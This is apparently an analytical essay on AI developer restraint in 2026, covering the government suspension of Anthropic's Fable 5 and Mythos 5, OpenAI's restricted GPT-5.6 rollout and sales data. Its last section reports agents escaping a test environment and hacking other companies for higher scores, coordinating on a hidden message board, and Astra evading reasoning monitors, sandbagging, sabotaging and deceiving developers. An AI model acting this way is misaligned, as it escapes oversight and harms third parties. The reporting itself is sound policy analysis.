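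A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for this, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

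Export controls are an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal can exploit the same fault. Semafor reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which would explain the choice better, but Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company. Officials may simply have wanted the models offline. Amodei phoned Lutnick after realising that the order would take them offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

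### Two accounts of the same day

Officials and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that led to the letter. The officials' side comes from anonymous interviews in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. It also comes from a post by the White House adviser David Sacks, described in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's side comes from people close to the company and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

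| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order, and Anthropic failed to honour it | Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and received explicit approval |
| How serious was the bypass? | It gave access to abilities that threatened national security | It was narrow, and gave no more help than other public models |
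| How did Anthropic respond on 12 June? | Officials spent hours asking it to fix or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | It received no details of the threat and never refused to fix a problem |

Accounts also conflicted on whether Amodei was available. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

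The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter making the same point, that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most advanced result in the report. However, Anthropic supplied much of this evidence, including Moussouris's copy of the report. The government says it ran its own tests but has not published them.

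The dispute over approval is harder to settle. One source close to Anthropic said only that the government "did not object", which is weaker than the explicit approval the company claimed elsewhere. Officials who saw a demonstration and stayed silent may not have thought they were approving anything. The dispute over refusal may also be partly a misunderstanding. Amodei told officials that the bypass was minor, and they may have taken this as a refusal to act.

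Any goodwill Anthropic had earned in April should have helped it here too. The company was asking officials to accept its judgment that a flaw was not serious, and they did not. A senior official told Fox Business that dealing with the company had created a lack of trust. Another said some colleagues had thought it was time to give Anthropic a chance, but "those people are questioning that" now. Some officials had evidently become more willing to trust the company during the spring, but they changed their minds within a day or so.

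### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI) and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, according to a US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the new safeguards and the old ones, in place when the government shut the model down, were extraordinarily strong.

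Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit on 17 June and said in an interview released that week that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly". Asked whether the company threatened national security, he answered, "not now. But a week ago, maybe", according to China Daily's *Trump says he doesn't see Anthropic as US security threat* (2026). He was praising its response to the order, not its decision to withhold a model in April.

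On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. Access to Mythos 5 initially remained limited to approved American organisations. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access and to provide staff and computing power to support them.

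These promises are poor evidence that trust had returned, since officials who trusted the company would have asked for less. Anthropic also had strong reasons to agree. Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) notes that the company was preparing to list its shares, and investors would worry if the government could switch off its products at any time.

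### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios's report, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

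OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. In practice, OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

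OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said the model was below the Critical threshold for hacking set by the company's own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete attack by itself.

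CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the general release on 7 July and opened the model to everyone two days later, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was about as long as the couple of weeks Altman had told his staff to expect.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

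### An improvised review

Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get clearance. He expected officials to keep refusing general release until they had a standard for judging safety. He was too pessimistic, as GPT-5.6 came out within two weeks. But the administration still published no standard outsiders could use to check whether GPT-5.6 was safer than Fable 5 had been on 12 June.

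Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know why the government had restricted Anthropic and whether its rivals should expect the same. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the process a "backdoor licensing regime". Such a system has no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials could favour one developer over another without anyone being able to prove it.

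Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model. They would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened Fable 5's 19-day suspension, but the written finding would have let Anthropic contest the government's evidence. The think tank also wants CAISI to lead the reviews, which would require more money. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and would need $84 million a year to carry out the administration's own AI plan, according to an estimate cited in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

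Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the controls rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no review by other agencies because the law does not require one for this kind of letter. He also called the controls a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Other officials said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

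This defence has some merit. If officials really believed that anyone could use Fable 5 for serious attacks, they could not wait until August for a framework. But urgency does not explain why they gave Anthropic no details of the threat, since the company could have fixed the problem sooner if it had known what it was.

Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. The White House can truthfully call the order's framework voluntary because the power to punish a company comes from export law, but the distinction makes little difference to a company that has seen what happened to Fable 5.

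The framework that agencies finished around the start of August did little to answer the complaints about secrecy. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the White House kept the details classified and excluded models that anyone can download. A Semafor columnist criticised the secrecy but suspected that the government did not yet have a mature method to hide. Excluding downloadable models matters for the argument from competition, because a review that covers only hosted American models cannot delay a substitute such as Kimi K3.

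### What Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos

No official is on record in the summer of 2026 as citing Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview as a reason to accept its word or to give it lighter conditions than its rivals. Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI, which had not withheld a model, received a request.

The decision may still have brought Anthropic access. Bessent was among the first officials to raise the alarm about Mythos, and he worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to renew contact with the company after the Pentagon dispute. He also helped finish the June order. But the model's abilities alone may have been enough, since officials would hardly have ignored Mythos if Anthropic had put it on general sale. OpenAI also had meetings at the White House, though it had not withheld a comparable model.

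Anthropic's influence on the government's methods is easier to see. To reduce the risk from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, officials used the approach Anthropic had taken in April, which was to give a model to a small group of trusted organisations first. This weakens the objection that a company that waits merely loses the market to its rivals, because by late June the government was making OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wait too. But OpenAI's delay was short, and officials might have thought of limited previews without Anthropic's example. Stan noted that OpenAI had already released a specialised hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security teams.

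The companies differed in too many other ways for their treatment to show whether restraint earned the government's trust. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic was suing the government. A large technology company had complained to officials about Fable 5, but there is no report of a similar complaint about GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials decided to act, and recalling a product takes more force than delaying one. OpenAI then had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's experience. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the ultimate effect was that companies "will not screw with the White House".

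Sacks and a White House official both said that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the controls. They had an obvious reason to say so, because Anthropic was accusing the government of retaliation in court. The official who complained that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" also suggests that the earlier quarrel still affected how officials saw the company. Withholding Mythos may have helped Anthropic less than the quarrel hurt it, or it may equally have made no difference. Telling which is right would require a case in which a company on good terms with the government had also held a model back.

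Foreign governments learned from the shutdown that Anthropic could not guarantee them access, however much they trusted its judgment. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries relied too much on American models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call".

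### Whether warnings invite control

Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to how officials treated it. In April it had said publicly that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale, and Fable 5 was a slightly stronger model than that with safeguards added. Its case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended on the safeguards. Officials who believed the warning could see even a small gap in them as a way to reach the dangerous model.

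Axios reported that the company had alarmed the administration by how it described its model's abilities. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Yet GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at the simulated attack, and the government had not restricted it. OpenAI had not presented that model as too dangerous to sell. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that leads the discussion of AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern. If so, officials hold a company with a reputation for caution to a higher standard.

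GPT-5.6 is evidence against this explanation. OpenAI described the model as below its most serious threshold and better at fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, but the government limited it anyway. By late June, strong hacking ability was enough to attract attention without an alarming announcement. Officials still measured the model against Mythos, though, so Anthropic's warning had at least helped set the standard for everyone.

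Government control can be a reasonable result of a warning, since a regulator should act when a developer reports a danger. Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government ought to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The problem arises if a company that reports a danger is treated worse than one that keeps quiet about a similar model. In the two-company game used for the argument from competition, t was the reward for waiting. A penalty for speaking openly would reduce t for a company that explains why it is waiting, but not for one that waits in silence, as Anthropic did in 2022. It would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly or describe their results more mildly.

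After the suspension, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about CAISI, which relies on developers to share their models, and recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer.

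## Whether customers reward restraint

Customers could give a company a reason to be careful even where governments do not. The claim is that when two products match in quality and price, buyers prefer the one from a supplier that has held a model back.

The best test would be an experiment in which researchers offered buyers two equivalent products and told a randomly chosen half that one supplier had withheld a dangerous model. Real purchases are the next best evidence because they cost the buyer money, but suppliers differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference led to the purchase. Buyers' own explanations are weaker evidence, and general opinion about delaying powerful models is weaker still, because people can hold it without giving anything up. Most of the argument about Anthropic's customers has relied on purchases.

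### Sales before and after April 2026

Ramp, a business payments company, measures what share of the American businesses on its platform pay each AI supplier. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, writes monthly updates. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* covers February 2026, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers October.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's change that month, in points | Businesses paying OpenAI | What else happened |
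|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | About 35% | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% | The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | Anthropic launched and then suspended Fable 5 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | Fable 5 returned, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone |
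| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | Both companies had been cutting prices |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | Anthropic published its plans to sell shares |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption in April, the month it withheld Mythos Preview, but its adoption had grown faster in both February and March. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that customers rewarded restraint. If Anthropic had repeated March's gain in April, its adoption would have reached 36.9%. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) describes frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude that spring, which may have slowed growth regardless of what buyers thought of the decision.

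The jump between April and June is not good evidence either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives the changes for June, and subtracting them puts Anthropic at 41.0% and OpenAI at 39.6% in May. Both companies would then have gained about seven points in one month. A change in Ramp's data or methods is more likely to explain this than a sudden rise in demand for both.

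The index is also a weak guide to which supplier a business prefers, because many businesses pay for both. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some kind of AI. The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that the index counts paying companies, not how much they spend. The difference matters because, according to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two suppliers' revenue from Ramp's customers. In October, Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI, but spending on tokens grew by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI.

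Anthropic's revenue was also growing rapidly before April. The State of AI reports the company's own figures for run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The run rate was $14 billion in February and about $47 billion in the spring. Amodei said revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, which ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and considers this disappointing by the company's standards.

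Older market surveys show the same rise, though they disagree about who was ahead. Menlo Ventures (2025), a substantial investor in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025), estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use by the middle of 2025 and OpenAI 25%, down from 50% at the end of 2023. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI well ahead, with about 56% of business spending. Menlo measured use and a16z measured spending, so they could both be right. Both firms found Anthropic gaining ground, and Menlo's figures date from well before Mythos Preview existed and was withheld.

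### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

Anthropic sold several new products after April, including Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5. Its programming tool, Claude Code, was already driving much of its growth. A business that signed up in July might have admired the company's caution, but it might just as easily have wanted a better programming assistant.

Scarcity could also have attracted buyers, in which case demand should have weakened once anyone could buy a similar model, whereas admiration for the company's caution should have lasted. Fable 5 did sell poorly for such a capable model. In July, its first full month on sale, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of tokens and 23% of spending at OpenAI. In late August,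 Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at 11%.

This fits the scarcity explanation, but price is a simpler one. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, businesses spent three and a half times as much on the cheaper Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp figures reproduced by Willison (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that by August some companies were making cheaper models the default for their staff.

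The organisations that used Mythos Preview in April are a poor sample of customers, because Anthropic chose them and gave them free use of a model that nobody else could sell them. Their enthusiasm shows that the model was useful, but not that they would have picked Anthropic over an equally capable rival.

The growth of Elon Musk's xAI suggests that buyers do not insist on restraint. The company released Grok 4 in 2025 without a safety report. In February 2026, less than 2% of Ramp's businesses were xAI customers. Renamed SpaceXAI, it reached 6.3% in October and gained twice as many percentage points that month as Anthropic, though from a much smaller base. Some buyers may still have avoided it on safety grounds, but too few to prevent its rapid growth.

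Even so, customers' trust could increase revenue enough to pay for a delay without the effect being visible in these figures. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If Fable 5 brought in 11.4% of that, as it did among Ramp's businesses, it earned roughly $150 million a week. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. Withholding such a model for that long would cost about $1.3 billion if all of its revenue were lost, and a 2% increase in Anthropic's revenue over the following year would repay it.

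A 2% increase in customers would raise Anthropic's share in Ramp's index by less than one percentage point, and the company gained more than that in October alone. Such an effect would be impossible to distinguish from those of price cuts, outages and new models. The true cost of a delay might be lower, because some customers would buy an older Claude model in the meantime, or higher, if an early launch would have won new ones. Either way, the sales record cannot rule out that restraint attracts enough customers to be worthwhile.

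### What buyers and the public say

In its 2024 survey, Menlo asked businesses why they had changed models, and 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% a wider range of abilities (quoted in Willison, 2024). Security and safety narrowly came first, but the category is too broad to show much about whether customers reward restraint. A bank may cite security because it wants its customers' records kept private, yet have no view on whether its supplier should withhold a model that is good at hacking.

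According to the same passage, some businesses moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the best model available. Menlo's next survey, of 150 technical leaders in 2025, found that performance determined businesses' choice of supplier, according to BigDATAwire (2025). Technical leaders may give more weight to performance than a company's lawyers or directors would. Neither Menlo's surveys nor Ramp's payment records isolate the effect of withholding a model.

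Polls on whether companies should delay powerful models would not measure whether customers reward restraint. Someone can sincerely want every developer to wait and still buy the best model on sale, because one purchase will not change how fast the industry moves. Strong public support for delay would therefore be more useful as an argument for a law than as a forecast of sales.

There is some evidence that people reward a company's principles when they can see them clearly. In early 2026 Claude climbed to second place among downloads in Apple's App Store as people backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs the Pentagon*. The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz said they had started using Claude. Businesses did not seem put off by the government's hostility. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that they "shrugged it off", and Anthropic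 made its largest monthly gain just after the Pentagon called it a security risk.

In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, one Anthropic investor said some backers feared that the company's refusal in the Pentagon dispute would make it look hostile and anti-American. Other investors pointed out that the government provided very little of Anthropic's revenue.

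Kharazian found a preference for Anthropic that performance and price could not easily explain. In February Anthropic won about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. He considered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly comparable, and Codex was cheaper. Yet Anthropic was turning away business because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. He suggested that the company had become "cool", and that buyers might choose a model partly to express who they are.

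This is the closest comparison of equal products in the sales data, and it suggests that reputation is worth money. It does not show which part of the reputation buyers were paying for. The Pentagon dispute can explain little of February's growth, because Anthropic did not refuse the Pentagon's terms until the 26th. Refusing to let a customer use a model for surveillance is also different from refusing to sell the model. Supporters could reward the Pentagon refusal by switching to Claude the same day, but they could not reward Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview by buying that model.

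### Thompson's argument that safety is good business

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson explains in more detail how safety helps Anthropic commercially. He starts from the danger that AI models will become interchangeable, since developers spend billions on a leading model and cheap open models, mostly Chinese, soon imitate it. A developer can protect itself by dealing directly with users and taking over the work they now do in other companies' software. It also needs records of real use, which help it train better models.

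Thompson argues that Anthropic can justify each of these commercial aims as a safety measure. It can keep customers' data to detect attacks, limit outside developers' access to its models to prevent misuse, and hinder competitors to slow a dangerous race. He thinks the justifications work because Anthropic's leaders believe them, which gives the company "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". OpenAI, by contrast, spent years fighting over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company, and lost many of its staff to Anthropic.

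On this account, safety helps Anthropic mainly by attracting researchers and by giving it a principled reason to do what also suits it commercially. Customers need not value restraint, and may just buy the better models those researchers build. Thompson could therefore be right that safety is good for business even if holding models back does not build customer trust.

His argument is hard to test because almost any policy can serve some commercial purpose in the end. But one of his predictions can be partly checked against sales figures. If Anthropic did not lose many customers over the 30-day retention of their data that came with Fable 5, he expected the company to start training on that data eventually.

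The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose from 42.4% in June to 44.8% in October, so the data retention policy did not drive customers away from the company in large numbers. It does seem to have driven some away from Fable 5, but they could use Anthropic's other models instead. In *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, Kharazian told the Financial Times that the retention rules had hampered Fable 5's adoption. The newspaper attributes the rules to the Trump administration, though Anthropic had announced them at the launch, three days before the government intervened. Mowshowitz also blames data retention for part of the slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

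That result counts against the stronger version of Thompson's argument, in which every safety policy is also good for business, because this one had a visible commercial cost. The other half of his prediction remains open, and customers would struggle to check whether Anthropic was training on their data.

Anthropic's approach to investors also gives some reason to doubt that restraint attracts customers. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its planned share sale, Anthropic describes its commitment to safety on the cover and tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. But Mowshowitz, who read the full document, thought Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tried to sound like a normal company. If its managers believed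 that costly restraint brought in customers, they had a good reason to tell investors so, though they may have worried that investors would see only the cost.

### Careful suppliers and dependable ones

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that businesses that build a model into their work also need it to stay available, which restraint can threaten. George Gerchow, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), said companies now had proof that a government could force a supplier to withdraw a model. He added that five or six of a company's software suppliers might rely on the same model, so a single suspension could disrupt them all. In *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*, Patience (2026) wrote that the event had turned a theoretical risk for businesses into a practical one.

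Security teams were among the most frustrated. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift its ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers could make full use of similar models. She warned that a rule based on nationality would divide technical teams, which often include foreign staff, and might push people towards less visible workarounds.

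These customers mostly blamed the government, so their complaints are not evidence that they disliked Anthropic's caution. Not all of them opposed restrictions in principle. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, thought Mythos should not necessarily be restricted yet, but that later models might be dangerous enough to justify restrictions. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and its revenue growth recovered after a setback in June.

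Customers can trust a supplier to be careful, meaning that it will not sell them something dangerous or carelessly made. They can also trust it to be dependable, meaning that it will keep providing what they rely on. Withholding a model may strengthen a company's reputation for care while making customers wonder what else it might refuse them. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was an extreme form of that worry.

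Safeguards create the same tension on a smaller scale, as Fable 5's limits on biology did for biologists. Anthropic's hidden limits on building advanced language models caused more anger, although the company expected them to affect only about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Thompson pointed out that the policy showed Anthropic was able and willing to alter its models silently to get the outcome it preferred. Customers who accept an open refusal can still object to paying for a model that the company has secretly made less capable.

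The two kinds of trust conflict least when a company is careful before it launches. Delaying a model denies customers an opportunity but doesn't disrupt their work, because they haven't built anything on it yet. Withdrawing a model already in use does disrupt their work and may affect their own customers. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 made most buyers wait 13 days, while the suspension of Fable 5 took away a product that businesses had already started to use. Even a buyer who cares only about dependable service therefore has a reason to prefer a supplier that settles its safety problems and its differences with the government before a launch.

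Buyers can also protect themselves by using several suppliers, and the heaviest users already do. Among businesses that use platforms offering many models, 93.2% also pay Anthropic, 85.8% pay OpenAI and 96.4% pay at least one of them, according to Ramp. These figures imply that 82.6% pay both. This weakens the commercial reward for restraint, because a customer who admires the more careful company still pays its rival. It also makes restraint less costly, since a company that delays its next model may lose some of a customer's spending for a few weeks but keep the customer.

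## OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 onward: a pause under the company's own rules

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed work on the model, and less than four weeks later began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. No rule had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI had written its rule in advance, so outsiders could compare its actions with its promises. OpenAI also slowed down while its rivals kept releasing models, so the case also tests the argument from competition.

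| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Revealed that its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and paused some training at about this time |
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical, and stopped internal work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged it safe enough to release |
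| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Disclosed further incidents, and paused training again within hours |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

### The Hugging Face attack and the first pause

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and the pause probably ended before the company applied its rule to Astra. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped from a locked environment and broken into other companies' systems to get a higher score. OpenAI did not find out for a week. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that staff did not know about.

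OpenAI stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. If this pause began on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack, it ended around 4 August.

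Astra was not involved in the attack. The models responsible were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so a policy of pausing only at that level would not have required a pause in July.

### What the Critical threshold required

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the threshold. It can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

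OpenAI had promised to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights and automatic monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent.

This was a sensible way to reduce the danger, because a sealed training run is much safer than one with internet access. But it was more lenient than most people would expect from a promise to halt development. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards, or that the rule did not fully apply while the rating was uncertain. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it judged the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly acknowledged having a confirmed Critical model without adequate protection.

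Still, the company deserves credit for acting before it had a confirmed rating. If it had waited, it could have worked on Astra for another three and a half weeks without the new controls. It also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but may have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack ran commands on the user's computer. GPT-5.6 had found only parts of such an attack.

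OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in stages. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers would get it over the following days, according to the announcement quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). The most advanced hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Other defenders would get access later through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic had divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way.

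Before releasing a Critical model, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm from malicious users and from the model itself. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting help at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to screen for misuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

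To test whether Astra would repeat the July attack, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into nearby security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The tests ran without the companies' usual safeguards against hacking, so they measured the models' own behaviour.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra is better at controlling what that reasoning contains. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI replied that it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Even so, one of OpenAI's main safeguards works less well on Astra, the model for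 which it is most needed.

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its best-aligned model. Both assessments could be correct, since the tests were different, but OpenAI's results were not enough to show that the model would stay within its limits outside those tests.

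### The version that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI did halt a separate release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, while keeping GPT-6 Astra on sale. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what a user had asked for.

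OpenAI said it would base future versions on the same underlying model while trying to correct these faults. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not solve the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that any improvement held in other situations.

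A few days earlier, OpenAI had again paused the training of its latest models, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI itself linked the pause to another failure on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted environment. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

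### What the written rule added

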